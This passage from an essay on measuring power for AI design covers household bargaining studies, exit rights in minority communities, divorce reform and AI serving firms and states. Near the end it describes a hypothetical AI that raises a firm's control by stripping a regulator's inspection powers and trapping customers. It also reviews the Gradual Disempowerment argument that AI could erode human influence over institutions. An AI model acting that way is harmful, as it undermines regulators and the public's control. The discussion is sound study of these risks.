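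Bad data could also produce this pattern. If the survey recorded fathers' unearned income less accurately than mothers', the effect of fathers' income would look too small by the same factor for every outcome, so the ratio of mothers' to fathers' effects should be constant. The ratios ranged from about 4 to 18, but the estimates were too imprecise for Thomas to reject equality in any of the pairs he compared. Women with a pension or rental income of their own may also differ from other women in ways the survey missed.

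Results for the adults' own choices conflict. Thomas cites work by Schultz in Thailand, where a woman's unearned income did more than her husband's to keep her out of paid work, and the reverse was true for men. But when McElroy and Horney tested their own bargaining model, they could not reject the hypothesis that each spouse's unearned income had the same effect on how much the couple worked.

A British reform of the late 1970s offered a better test, because families did not choose it. According to Pollak, Margaret Thatcher's government changed the child allowance so that substantial sums moved from husbands to wives. Lundberg, Pollak and Wales reported in 1997 that spending on women's and children's clothing then rose relative to spending on men's, and that the increase was substantial and statistically significant. Pollak reads this as evidence for the separate spheres model and against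 the divorce threat model.

However, *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?* (Hotchkiss, 2005) found that spending on women's clothing also rose among childless couples, whom the reform did not affect. Hotchkiss concluded that the data could rule out neither bargaining nor pooling. A later analysis of many more kinds of spending found that mothers and children gained at fathers' expense, with no similar shift among childless couples. The clothing result is weak evidence on its own, but this broader pattern is hard to explain if couples pool everything.

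In *Grandmothers and Granddaughters*, Duflo (2003) studied a much larger payment. In the early 1990s South Africa extended its old-age pension to the black population on equal terms. By 1993 it paid most recipients 370 rand a month, about twice the median income per person in rural areas. Women qualified at 60 and men at 65, subject to a means test. Many pensioners lived with their grandchildren, so Duflo could compare the children's weight for their height according to whether they lived with an eligible woman or an eligible man. She controlled for whether they lived with people slightly too young to qualify.

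A pension paid to a woman raised girls' weight for height by 1.19 standard deviations, a very large effect. The estimated effect of a man's pension was slightly below zero. A second method, which compared the heights of younger and older children, gave an effect of 1.16 standard deviations for women's pensions.

The contrast between men and women is less certain than it appears from these figures. Far fewer children lived with an eligible man, so the estimate for men's pensions is compatible with anything from a large loss to a gain of about 1.3 standard deviations. If the recipient's sex made no difference, a gap this large between eligible women and eligible men would still arise by chance about one time in nine.

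A pension paid to a woman did not benefit everyone in her household equally, either. Duflo found no clear effect on boys, and the effect on girls' weight was statistically significant only when the eligible woman was their mother's mother. *Public policy and extended families*, a study of the same programme, found that prime-age adults' working hours dropped sharply when an older woman or man in the household reached pension age, according to its 2003 abstract. Those adults may have gained free time, but we can't tell from their hours whether they had any say over the pension. *The effect of old age pensions on child deprivation*, a later study of the same pensions, addresses that question more directly. It reports that the pensions increased women's power over household decisions, which in turn reduced deprivation among children.

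These tests cover only part of household life. Pollak writes in an earlier paper that economists have given unearned income more attention than its importance in family budgets warrants. The tests also concern who influences spending, whereas a home assistant may affect time, information and access to devices far more than it affects income.

### What people would pay to be in control

Asking members what control is worth to them is more direct than inferring it from clothes and groceries. In *Measuring and Changing Control*, Almås, Armand and colleagues (2018) did this with women in poor households in Macedonia. Their families had taken part in a programme that paid cash if the children attended secondary school. The programme had randomly chosen, for each municipality, whether to offer the money to the mother or to the head of the household, usually a man. The researchers measured how much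 a woman would give up to receive a transfer herself rather than have it go to her partner.

Suppose a woman can choose between 100 paid to her partner and 80 paid to her. If the household pools its income, taking the 80 would waste 20, so she should never do it. If she does take the 80, controlling the money is worth at least 20 to her. A woman who already decides how the household spends its money has little reason to pay for control, so her willingness to give up a large sum suggests that she has little power now.

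In the working paper, Almås and colleagues report that women were willing to pay less in places where the programme had offered the money to mothers. In the published version, they interpret this as stronger empowerment, meaning power within the household rather than a quantity in bits. Because the offer was assigned at random, it probably caused the difference.

A low price could have other explanations in a single household. A woman might refuse to pay because she fears her partner's reaction, or because he would take the money anyway. An AI that used such a question to find out who lacks control would have to ask it privately, and should not assume that everyone who refuses to pay is content.

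### What living together adds

Households still matter to their members' control even though pooling fails. Dina and Omar would each have 400 a month to spend if they lived apart. Together they have 1,200, which is 400 more than their combined total apart, because they share rent and heating. But a partner who controls less than a third of the 1,200 has less to spend than they would living alone.

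Marginal Revolution's *The economies of scale of living together* (2009) quotes a study that used couples' satisfaction with their finances to estimate how much they saved by living together and how they divided their resources. The study found substantial savings, especially among couples who had lived together for some time. Wives received almost half of the household's resources on average, but the share varied between couples.

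More recent estimates suggest that the division depends on time and place. *Gender inequality in expenditure Great Britain 1978 to 2019* (2025) infers each adult's share from spending surveys by assuming that people's preferences are similar in certain respects. It estimates that women's relative share rose by 12 to 13 percentage points over the period, from well below men's to roughly equal. Inequality between individuals therefore rose by less than inequality between households. By contrast, Velilla and Coelho's *Intra-Household Consumption Inequality in Brazil* found that men received more than women in families of every size it studied.

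A person can receive money without controlling it. If Omar gives Dina 600 a month because he is fond of her, she has an equal share only as long as he stays fond of her. In Barry's terms, some of her success is luck. The weight μ in the collective model is ambiguous in the same way, because it could be high due to affection or power, and we couldn't tell which from spending alone. Someone who wants an AI to count each person's share in group decisions could use μ as a rough estimate of that share, but would also need to know whether Dina could change how the money is spent when Omar disagreed.

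Given this evidence, an AI that counts only individuals' control must still include the household in its forecast. It would miss the shared rent if it calculated what each partner could do while the other did nothing, and it would miss the bargaining if it divided the household's total equally. The household's ability to create new options is a reason to count groups' control separately, but not as a substitute for counting each member's control.

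Means-tested British benefits such as Universal Credit treat a couple as one unit and so assume that the partners share their income. The Women's Budget Group warns in *Distribution of Money* (2021) that this can hide poverty within a household that isn't poor overall, and sometimes financial abuse. The group cites a 2010 study suggesting that some 30 per cent of couples in the European Union did not fully pool their income. An AI that treated each couple as one unit would make the same mistake about income, and also about control of calendars, cars and door locks.

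### An assistant that learns from several people

In an assistance game, a robot helps a person whose wishes it doesn't yet know. AI researchers have used these games to study how a robot could serve several people. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends them to any number of people with different wishes, each of whom is called a principal.

When an assistant serves several principals, they may have a reason to mislead it. Suppose three residents want the living room at 18, 20 and 22 degrees, and the assistant sets it to the average of what they ask for. Honest requests produce 20 degrees. If the third resident asks for 28 instead, the average becomes 22, exactly what she wants. Using the middle request instead of the average would remove her reason to exaggerate, but this relies on temperatures lying along a single scale.

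Gibbard's theorem, a result in voting theory, shows that this difficulty is general. In any procedure that uses no chance and has three or more possible outcomes, either one person dictates the result or someone will sometimes do better by adjusting their choices to what the others are likely to do.

Fickinger and colleagues looked for a way to discourage people from misrepresenting their preferences. In their "bandit apprentice" game, people first choose among options for themselves, and the robot then acts to maximise the sum of everybody's payoffs. Anyone who chooses a worse option to mislead the robot has to put up with it for a time. In the shared home, each resident might control the heating alone for a week before the assistant took over, and the third resident would have to spend her week at 28 degrees to make her exaggeration convincing.

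In a follow-up with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) turned this into a "collegial" mechanism that avoids the obstacle in Gibbard's theorem. People first do some work that benefits them and reveals their preferences, and the robot then adds to the total. Nobody dictates the result, more than two outcomes are possible, and each person does best by behaving honestly, whatever the others do.

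The robot in these games still maximises the sum of everyone's benefits, so it could keep the home too cold for one resident if the others gained enough. The games also assume that each person can demonstrate their preferences, which a partner without a login can't do.

An assistant that increases people's control has less reason to ask what they want, so they have less reason to misstate it. But household members could still mislead it about what they are able to do. Heitzig and Potham's formula gives more weight to whoever seems weakest, so a partner who pretends not to understand online banking might get the most help.

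### Who holds the password

Household members already share assistants built on language models. A scoping review, *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), describes households whose members share a smart-home assistant but want different temperatures. It also describes people whose separate assistants deal with each other on their behalf. In a family, separate assistants would give each adult their own representative, but an adult with a better assistant could have an advantage in bargaining.

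Studies of ordinary smart homes suggest that household members don't automatically get equal access. *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (2026) summarises earlier research in which the people with more authority in a household often managed devices for the others and could use them to monitor or influence what the others did. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026) reports what domestic workers in the UK said about smart devices, including those in their own homes. In many of these homes, men managed the settings and permissions while women were "passenger users". One participant said of a home device, "My dad bought it and has the only admin permissions." These accounts don't establish how common the pattern is, but they show how buying a device can give the buyer control over other people's data.

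The collective model gives a reason to expect such effects to spread. An administrator who can see the others' spending, read their messages to the assistant or lock them out of the car gains an advantage in disagreements about other things. The household's total control may well rise at the same time, because someone has set up the heating properly.

Skill, like ownership, can give some members of a household control over others. *AI For Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025) warns that technically proficient members can dominate the privacy settings of a shared home, marginalising older adults and people with little digital experience, and might override shared decisions. It proposes using generative AI as a neutral intermediary to explain the settings and make them easier to use. Such an assistant would increase the less skilled members' individual power, but it would do little for someone who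 understood a setting but lacked permission to change it.

A designer could reduce these problems by giving every adult a separate login with equal permissions, and by requiring all of them to agree before anyone could become sole administrator. The household would still need a rule for shared decisions, such as the living room temperature, but each person could keep control of private ones, such as who can read their messages, whatever the others preferred.

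Care is harder because one adult may need another to make some decisions. Li, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Book, On Whose Terms?*, studied summaries of an older person's daily life that a language model writes from sensor data for relatives who live elsewhere. Such a summary lets a son decide when to phone or visit, but it may also take away his mother's control over who knows that she slept until noon. If the AI counts the family as one unit, his gain can hide her loss. If it counts him as the user because he pays for the service, she becomes a bystander, like the one that the assistants on the grid sometimes trapped or froze.

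Suppose a care robot can follow any of eight morning routines. If the son chooses the routine from his office, he has 3 bits of control and his mother has 0. If she chooses instead, those figures are reversed, but the family's total is still 3 bits. A doctor might advise against two of the routines because the mother could fall. The robot could then rule out those two and let her choose among the other six, leaving her with log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits.

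## Dissenting members and the right to leave

An AI that helps a family, a religious community or a nation usually takes its instructions from a parent, an elder or a minister. Any control the AI adds goes first to that person, who can use it against members who disagree. Suppose the elders of a religious community choose among eight codes of conduct, and an AI that runs the community's school, housing and phones enforces their choice. The elders hold all 3 bits of the community's control, which leaves a member who dislikes the code with none.

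Since the 1990s, political theorists have argued about a similar problem: how much power democracies should give minority groups over their own schools and family law. They call dissenters within these groups "internal minorities". Shachar (2000), in *The Puzzle of Interlocking Power Hierarchies*, describes a "paradox of multicultural vulnerability", in which a policy meant to protect a minority from the wider society strengthens those who already dominate the minority. This often harms women, because a community that controls marriage and divorce also controls who keeps the property and the children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiculturalism* (2010) adds that leaders may exaggerate their group's unity to strengthen their case for special treatment.

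The official version of a group's traditions can also be wrong. Green's *Rights of Exit* (1998) cites a Canadian case about women who lost their legal status as members of an aboriginal people when they married outsiders. There was some evidence that the rule came from colonial legislation, and the court accepted testimony that membership had traditionally been much more fluid. An AI that used the written rules to learn what the group wanted would have missed this.

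### Is freedom to leave enough?

This debate takes its terms from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation gets worse, its members can leave (exit) or stay and press for change (voice). Leaders have more reason to listen to people who might leave. But if the sharpest critics leave first, those who remain may have nobody to speak for them.

In *Are there any Cultural Rights?* (1992), the political theorist Chandran Kukathas argues that freedom to leave is enough. He holds that groups have no rights of their own, that individuals have the right to form associations and to leave them, and that the state should not interfere with what happens inside. He accepts that this means tolerating communities that enforce arranged marriages, leave children illiterate or deny their members conventional medical care. He thinks outside demands for reform would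 amount to "intolerance and moral dogmatism".

Some history supports him. As Shachar acknowledges, states have often oppressed minorities, and for a long time the common law gave a husband nearly absolute control over his wife's property. A woman in a minority community may have good reason to distrust both her elders and the government that offers to protect her from them.

Green tests the argument by comparing groups with states. Few people think that the right to emigrate makes other rights against the state unnecessary. Freedom to leave a group could replace other rights against the group only if leaving it were much less risky than leaving a country, and often it isn't. Hutterites, a Christian group, own their property in common. When a colony expelled two of its members and they sued for a share of its assets, the Supreme Court of Canada rejected their claim. Someone who leaves such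 a colony after working there for thirty years may therefore have to start again with nothing.

Shachar points out that the members a group treats worst often lack the money, language skills, outside contacts and confidence they need to leave. Kukathas's ideal state does nothing to provide these. Most members of such groups were also born into them, so it is hard to interpret their staying as consent. Shachar compares treating staying as consent to a nineteenth-century American legal doctrine that a wife who stayed with a violent husband had implicitly consented to the violence.

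The feminist political theorist Susan Moller Okin argued that growing up in such communities can leave women with little self-esteem or sense of entitlement. In the subtitle of *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), she calls for "realistic" rights of exit. She also suggested that some women might be better off if the culture they were born into gradually died out. Shachar replies that many women value their culture while objecting to how it treats them. Kukathas and Okin disagree about what the state should do, but under either view such a woman must choose between her rights and her community.

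Will Kymlicka, a liberal defender of minority rights, tries to avoid that choice by distinguishing two kinds of group right. He supports external protections, which reduce a group's vulnerability to the wider society, but rejects internal restrictions, which limit the freedom of the group's own members. An AI could follow the same rule by helping a community negotiate with a mining company while refusing to monitor community members' messages.

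The right to decide who belongs can protect a group from outsiders, but it can also let the group treat its women worse than its men. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a Pueblo people in the United States whose membership rule excludes the children of women who marry outside the group. An AI that helped defend the group's authority over membership would also be defending this rule, even if nobody had mentioned it.

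### The value of a way out

Heitzig and Potham's measure of individual power can show how much an exit is worth. Suppose a community's rule leaves a member only one way to live. With one attainable goal, she has log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If she can also leave and be sure of reaching whichever of three other ways of living she chooses, she has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If leaving succeeds only half the time, with ζ = 2 and no discount for delay, she has

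log₂ (1 + 3 × (½)²) = log₂ 1.75 = 0.81 bits.

With a one in ten chance of success, she has only 0.04 bits. Yet she may have the same legal right to leave in all three cases. A measure that counted this formal right would give her 2 bits each time, so the AI would have no reason to help her find work or learn the language spoken outside.

Channel capacity avoids part of this mistake. If the AI's model includes bus fares, the measure will not count a bus she can't pay for. But it will count a route she has never heard of, just as it counted heating settings that no resident could select. The measure that Heitzig and Potham propose takes into account what a person knows, so an assistant that hid the route from her would lower her score. That score still depends heavily on how success is defined. If the goal is only to be outside, she succeeds by reaching the bus stop, even if she has nowhere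 to sleep that night.

A measure can also ignore what a member loses by leaving. *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability* (2022) warns that relying on exit can add to vulnerable members' financial and emotional distress. *Individual Vulnerability and Cultural Transformation*, a review of a later book by Shachar, notes that leaving can cost people a critical part of their identity. To see how the measure handles such losses, suppose the member could live in any of the three other ways, either with or without seeing her family. Together with life under the community's rule, that makes seven possible goals. The table compares a list of these seven goals with a list of just the four ways of living.

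| Arrangement | Power if the list ignores family | Power if the list includes family |
|---|---|---|
| Rule, no way out | 0 | 0 |
| Rule, sure way out, family shuns leavers | 2 | 2 |
| Rule, sure way out, leavers can still visit | 2 | 2.81 |
| No rule, no way out | 2 | 2 |

Only the longer list gives the AI a reason to prefer a community that lets leavers visit. But even that list ranks a member who can live as she likes among her family equally with one who can have most of those lives only by losing her family. This follows from an axiom Heitzig and Potham call neutrality, under which power depends on how attainable a person's goals are, regardless of which goals they are. An AI that followed the measure could offer everyone a bus ticket instead of helping them change the rule, which is the choice Shachar objects to.

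Because the measure covers goals a person might have, it counts the ability to leave as part of every member's control, including members who are happy to stay. The AI can therefore protect that ability without finding out who wants to leave. This is an advantage because a list of likely leavers would endanger the people on it if the elders got hold of it.

### What easier divorce did

Being able to leave can also help people who never do, because it gives others in the group a reason to treat them better. Changes in American divorce law offer a way to test this. *Divorce Laws and Family Violence*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that earlier laws typically required either the consent of both spouses or proof that one of them was at fault. In 1969 California's governor, Ronald Reagan, signed a law that let either spouse end a marriage without the other's consent. Many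 other states followed at different times.

In *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, Stevenson and Wolfers used the differences in timing to compare changes in states that had introduced unilateral divorce with changes elsewhere. They found that in the states with unilateral divorce, suicide among women fell by 8 to 16 per cent and domestic violence fell by roughly 30 per cent for both men and women. They also estimated that the number of women murdered by their partners fell by about 10 per cent.

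The result for murder is the least certain. In the 2003 working paper, Stevenson and Wolfers called the evidence for it only suggestive, and they found no discernible effect on murders of men and no significant effect on men's suicide. They also put the long-run fall in women's suicide at around 20 per cent, above the published range, so the direction of that effect seems more certain than its size.

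The study is good evidence that a right to leave protects people, but weaker evidence that it protects those who stay married. The reform could have helped by ending violent marriages and by giving abused spouses more bargaining power in marriages that continued, and statewide suicide figures combine the two effects. Even a survey of couples who were still together could mislead, because average violence among them would fall if the most violent couples had separated, whether or not anyone else behaved better.

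An exit right also most benefits the member with the better alternative. Dina and Omar, who share 1,200 a month, each got 600 when the threat was a quarrel. Suppose divorce becomes easy enough to replace quarrelling as the threat, and would leave Omar with 700 and Dina with 100. Under the same bargaining model, he then gets 900 and she gets 300. To strengthen Dina's position, an AI would have to improve the life she could expect after a divorce, perhaps by helping her earn her own income.

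### Closed borders and costly resignations

More than two million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, when the government built the Berlin Wall to keep the rest in. Open opposition remained rare for most of the next three decades, although on Hirschman's original account, trapping the critics might have strengthened voice. A government that can stop people from leaving can usually stop them from protesting as well.

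In 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria to East Germans, and tens of thousands left that way while protests grew in East Germany. Hirschman had earlier expected more exit to mean less voice, and more voice to mean less exit, but in 1993 he concluded that the two had reinforced each other in this case. The Soviet Union had also stopped propping up allied governments by 1989, so the case can't show how much the open border achieved on its own.

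Employers can make leaving harder without preventing employees from resigning. A non-compete clause bars an employee from working for a rival for some time after resigning. An engineer who could stay in her job or move to any of three rival firms has 2 bits. If the clause covers all three and the courts enforce it, she has 0 bits, although she is still free to resign.

### What easy exit can destroy

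Some groups can exist only if their members are not entirely free to leave. In the savings group that bought sewing machines, the person who draws the first lot receives 200 after paying in only 20. If she could leave with her machine and owe nothing, the other members would be left short, and people who expected this would not join. They would save alone instead, which usually takes longer. A sensible exit right would let her leave but still require her to pay what she owes.

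Commitment can raise scores on the measure itself. Heitzig and Potham prove that, under certain assumptions, their AI would do best to commit in advance to a particular way of behaving, because a person who knows how it will react can plan better and so reach more goals. Promises between members of a group can help them in the same way.

Commitment could make up for a harder exit. Suppose that tying its members more closely lets a community offer them more ways to live inside it, but lowers the chance that an attempt to leave succeeds from 1 to ½. Four ways of living inside would give each member log₂ (4 + ¾) ≈ 2.25 bits, compared with 2 bits under the single rule with a sure exit. Three would give only 1.91 bits. The elders would have to show that ordinary members could choose among the four, since options that only the elders controlled would add nothing to anyone else's score.

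Paying people who leave raises a similar problem. If a colony of fifty owns a farm worth 5 million and ten members leave with equal shares, the others have to pay them 1 million, perhaps by selling a fifth of the land. A smaller payment might give a leaver most of what she needs. If a year's rent raised her chance of making a life outside from one in ten to one in two, her power would rise from 0.04 to 0.81 bits. The colony would keep its farm, though it might still lose the younger workers it depends on.

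A nation can't promise exit to everyone, because a person who leaves one country has to enter another. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes a right to leave any country but no general right to settle in a different one. According to a summary of the book containing Kukathas (2013), *Exit, freedom and gender*, a right of exit depends partly on the society a person wishes to enter and on that person's own role and status. Dissenters usually can't take territory with them either. John Locke thought that people who had only tacitly consented to a government were free to go, provided they gave up their land. For a small people with one homeland, leaving may mean giving up the only place where anyone speaks their language.

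### Changing the terms without leaving

Members who can't leave, or don't want to, need some other protection. Voice lets them object without giving up their families and their culture. Some feminist theorists propose that a community discuss a disputed practice and give special weight to the women it affects most. Green cites the legal scholar Denise Réaume, who argues that the standards of most such groups are vague enough to leave room for dissent. An AI could help by collecting objections without revealing who made them.

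But voice doesn't guarantee that a member will get what she asks for. If she has a one in ten chance of winning whichever of three changes she requests, voice adds 0.04 bits, the same as an exit that succeeds one time in ten. As with a vote, her share of influence also tends to shrink as the group grows. Voice is probably most useful together with an exit, since leaders who can safely ignore every complaint have little reason to hold the discussion.

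A veto always works but, as in the shared home, it can only block changes. In the community whose rule permits only one way to live, a veto is worth 0 bits while the rule stands. Giving everyone a veto would leave the dissenters worse off, because any traditionalist could then block reform.

A guaranteed minimum gives each member some choices that nobody else in the group can take away. If a member can always choose between two ways of living inside the community, she has 1 bit of empowerment without having to persuade anyone or leave. Canada's constitution takes this approach by guaranteeing aboriginal and treaty rights equally to men and women. An assistant could be built with a similar minimum, so that it would let each adult hold their own money, make private calls and get accurate information about life outside, whatever the elders asked for.

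Someone outside the group usually has to enforce the minimum, and heavy-handed enforcement can backfire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cécile Laborde found that banning headscarves in French public schools encourages some Muslim parents to move their daughters to religious schools. Those girls then meet fewer people with different views, so a ban intended to free them can make it harder for them to leave the group later. An AI that overrode elders on every custom it judged restrictive might similarly lead a community to stop using it, and dissenting members would then lose its help.

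Shachar's own proposal falls between exit and a guaranteed minimum. Her chapter *Transformative accommodation* recommends that the group and the state share authority over members and compete for their loyalty, so that both have a reason to treat them well. A member could then turn to the state on one matter and still rely on the community for the others.

An Israeli case that Shachar describes shows how a partial exit might work. A Muslim woman sought child support from the alleged father of her daughter, who was born outside marriage. The religious courts, which had sole authority over questions of Muslim paternity, held that he had no legal obligation. The Supreme Court left that ruling in place for religious purposes but allowed a claim in a civil court, under a secular law that requires all parents to support their children. The girl gained a way to seek support without leaving her community.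 This works only if the community tolerates it. If the elders expel anyone who goes to a civil court, a member who uses the partial exit loses as much as one who leaves altogether.

Children need a guaranteed minimum most, since they can't yet leave and may never learn how. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the United States Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to withdraw their children from school at 14, two years before compulsory schooling ended. Kymlicka objects when a sect keeps children out of school so that they won't be tempted to leave. Halley replies in *Culture Constrains* that every policy of preserving a culture through its children does something similar, because raising a child in any culture instills that culture in the child. If she is right, even an AI tutor can't give a child a neutral upbringing. But it can still teach the reading, arithmetic and majority language that an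 adult would need to live elsewhere, alongside whatever faith the parents want taught.

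## AI that serves firms and states

A government or a large firm can affect millions of people and pay for far more AI than any of them can, whereas the elders who set a community's code of conduct may govern a few hundred. The usual argument for strengthening such large institutions anyway is that ordinary people can do very little without working ones.

### What people can't do alone

A town of 10,000 people needs a flood wall that costs 1 million and would save each of them 300 in damage. A resident who gives 100 pays for a ten-thousandth of the wall. Even if a partial wall gave protection in proportion to its length, that gift would save the resident only 0.03, so nobody who thinks only of their own losses will contribute. A council can tax everyone 100, build the wall and leave each resident 200 better off.

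Courts widen people's options in a less visible way. Suppose a person has four possible goals, such as opening a shop or renting out a room, and each succeeds only if someone else keeps a contract. Heitzig and Potham's measure, with ζ = 2 and no discount for delay, gives her log₂ (4 × 0.9²), or 1.70 bits of individual power, where courts work well and people keep nine contracts in ten. In a weak state where people break half of their contracts, she has log₂ (4 × 0.5²), or 0 bits.

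Governments have less time to decide whether to hand work to AI when defence is at stake. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) warn at length about what AI may do to institutions, but they also expect that a state relying on people for its defence and economic development could fall behind states that give more of this work to AI. Citizens of the slower state might then lose their say to a foreign government. They also acknowledge that AI could reduce crime and petty corruption and make public services more efficient.

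These are good reasons to want institutions that can act, but weaker reasons to give institutions their own entries in an AI's objective, because people's scores already include the benefits. The 1.70 bits are part of the would-be shopkeeper's score, so an AI that counted only individuals would have reason to help the court. If the AI also counted the court's control, it would value a power to confiscate shops, even though that power does nothing for her.

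A plan to strengthen institutions now and individuals later would give the institutions more influence over whether the second stage ever happened.

### How a firm's score goes up

An online retailer can afford sixteen ways of running its warehouses. A regulator would stop four of them as unsafe, and the staff would refuse to carry out four others. Four more would raise prices and fail because customers would go to a rival. The firm can choose among the remaining four, including the one it uses now. If a blocked plan leaves things as they are, the firm has 2 bits of control.

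An AI that maximised the firm's control could raise the score like this:

| Change | Plans that would work | Firm's control, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 |
| Robots replace the staff who would refuse | 8 | 3 |
| The regulator loses its power to inspect | 12 | 3.58 |
| Customers can no longer move their accounts to a rival | 16 | 4 |
| Extra profit doubles the number of plans the firm can afford | 32 | 5 |

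Data raises the score by making results more reliable. If the retailer can't tell how customers will react to a price cut, the outcome depends partly on chance, which adds no control. With detailed records of each customer's purchases, the firm can choose the price that will have the effect it wants, much as a resident who can see the other switch on the staircase can control the lamp.

Even if the managers don't want to run an unsafe warehouse, the AI would have a reason to weaken the regulator, because empowerment counts everything the firm could do. An AI that maximised profit would at least compare the cost of lobbying with what the unsafe plans would earn, and would leave the regulator alone if they would earn nothing.

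Listing the firm alongside its workers would limit the damage if the AI used Heitzig and Potham's formula for aggregate power. With ξ = 1, raising the firm from 2 bits to 4 lowers its term in the sum from 0.25 to 0.0625. If thirty workers had 2 bits each, a loss of more than about 0.036 bits each would outweigh the firm's gain. An AI that serves only the firm has no such limit, because the workers are bystanders to it, like the manager's colleagues in the meeting-room example.

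This calculation is the same whether or not a firm is really an agent, because the designer only has to treat the firm's options as the quantity to increase.

### What people hand over to organisations

People often willingly give organisations control over their resources in return for benefits, which James Coleman says they gain "at the price of loss of power". He describes this exchange using Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means's distinction between the right to benefit from a resource and the right to decide how to use it. Someone who pays into a pension fund, for example, keeps a claim on the proceeds, while the fund decides which shares to buy and how to vote them.

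Each of these exchanges can be sensible. The saver probably gets a better pension, and shares worth 10,000 would have given her almost no influence over a large company. But a fund that invests for 100,000 savers may have a lot of influence, and the fund's managers decide how to use it.

Coleman thought that such exchanges had changed society. Syracuse University Press summarises his book *The Asymmetric Society* as an account of how an imbalance grew over a hundred years between individuals and the "corporate actors" they deal with, among which he counted governments, businesses, trade unions and associations. Including both businesses and unions creates a difficulty for anyone who wants an AI to empower groups, because workers form unions partly to offset the power of employers. An AI that empowered every corporate actor would strengthen both, and which gained more would depend on which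 had more money to spend on AI.

The law has a similar imbalance. SUNY Buffalo Law School's *Planet of the APs* reports a 2005 lecture in which the legal scholar Marc Galanter asked whether corporations and other "artificial persons" were taking over the legal system. According to Berk's *Corporate Power and its Discontents*, Galanter contrasted organisations with individuals, and corporations with "primordial associations", which presumably include families and clans. If that contrast is sound, a household may have more in common with its members than with a bank. A designer could then have a reason to count a household's control that doesn't apply to a bank's.

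Coleman also proposed remedies, though a 1973 Kirkus review found his early essays on the subject thin. He suggested building countervailing power into each organisation, or returning some power to individuals such as owners and parents. One of his more concrete ideas was school vouchers, which let parents take the money for a child's schooling elsewhere. This gives a school a reason to listen to parents, but only while it needs pupils.

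### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues think much of what keeps institutions responsive is a need of this kind, and that AI could remove it. In their account, people influence economies and states deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy, but also simply because institutions can't run without them. A government needs people to earn taxable incomes, staff its offices, serve in its army and mostly obey the law without being forced to. Kulveit and colleagues suspect this second kind of influence may matter more than elections, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

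In the United States, workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Most people can buy what they want because somebody pays them to work. If AI did most of the work, and governments didn't redistribute the proceeds on an unprecedented scale, people would have less money to spend and firms would have less reason to make things for them.

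Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change. A firm that checks every decision with a person will be slower than one that doesn't. An AI system can be copied as soon as there are computers to run it, whereas a skilled worker needs years of training. Employing people also brings minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions, and few equivalent costs applied to AI in early 2025. Once workers and employers expect AI to take over a job, they stop investing in the skills for it, which makes the takeover more likely.

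None of these steps requires an AI to disobey its owner or seek power for itself. Rising wages wouldn't be much reassurance, because in a simplified model in the paper, wages grow as automation begins and then collapse before it is complete.

Automation can reduce citizens' control over their government even if their legal rights stay the same. If a government raises 80 of every 100 in revenue from people's wages and 20 from AI companies, it would lose 40 if half of the population stopped working. It would therefore be better off granting a demand that cost it 10. If automation reduced the share from wages to 10, the same strike would cost the government only 5, and it could save money by ignoring the demand.

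Even an AI that counts every person could miss a loss that comes in small enough pieces. In a population of a million people with 2 bits of power each, a series of business decisions might each give one owner an extra bit and take a millionth of a bit from everyone. Under Heitzig and Potham's formula, with ξ = 1, even the first decision lowers aggregate power, because one owner's extra bit offsets a loss of only about 0.7 millionths of a bit to everyone else. But no forecast of a firm's plans is likely to detect a difference that small. After 100,000 such decisions, each for a different owner, the other 900,000 people have lost a tenth of a bit each and aggregate power is lower than at the start. A designer worried about this needs rules for whole classes of decisions, because checking decisions one at a time will not reveal the problem.

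### Oil as a trial run

Some governments already rely mainly on outside income, such as oil revenue, instead of taxing their people's work. Political scientists call such countries rentier states. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 1987 book edited by Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani for the claim that these states become more independent of their citizens. People who pay little tax take less part in politics, and the government can use its income to keep the army and the wealthy loyal.

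The paper uses this as an illustration and doesn't test it. Norway is an exception, since it became rich from oil and remained a democracy. It already had elections, independent courts and strong unions when the oil money arrived, which suggests that new revenue does less harm where people can already hold a government to account. If so, established democracies that come to depend on AI companies for tax revenue would be at less risk.

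But oil revenue replaces only taxes. A government with oil wells still needs human soldiers, police and clerks, and AI might eventually do their jobs too. Norway is therefore weak evidence about a state that needs its citizens for neither taxes nor labor.

The claim also has a problem in the other direction, because institutions have often depended completely on people they treated terribly. Plantation owners in the American South couldn't have grown cotton without enslaved workers, yet gave them no say, because the owners could use force against anyone who refused to work or tried to leave. Kulveit and colleagues accept that states dependent on human beings have revoked rights and committed genocide. They argue that such states still faced limits, since a system that fails to meet basic human needs eventually collapses. But meeting basic needs is a much lower standard than serving people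 well.

People seem to benefit from being able to withhold something that an institution needs. In one of the paper's more hopeful examples, the governments of South Korea and Taiwan needed educated workers, so they invested in schools and the rule of law while they were still autocratic, and both countries became democracies about two generations later. Educated workers are harder to replace and better able to organise. Two cases can't establish a general rule, though, and both countries also had reasons to stay on good terms with democratic allies.

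The comparison with oil moderately supports the claim that a government listens less to its people when it needs them less, but it is much weaker evidence for the prediction that people will lose control of democratic governments altogether.

### Law, competition and elections

A natural reply is that institutions restrain each other. Governments regulate firms, voters replace governments, and a firm that treats its customers badly loses them to a competitor. Pensioners show how much elections can do by themselves. Most no longer work, so they can't strike, but politicians take great care not to offend them.

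Kulveit and colleagues give three answers. First, influence between institutions can flow in any direction. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to influence public policy and public attitudes, although the law was supposed to restrain them. Second, using one institution to fix another can leave people more dependent on the first. If AI takes over most jobs and the state supports everyone from taxes on AI companies, people will have an income, but the state will control it. Third, the pressure to replace people applies to every institution at once. Legislators will want AI advisers for much the same reasons that firms want AI managers.

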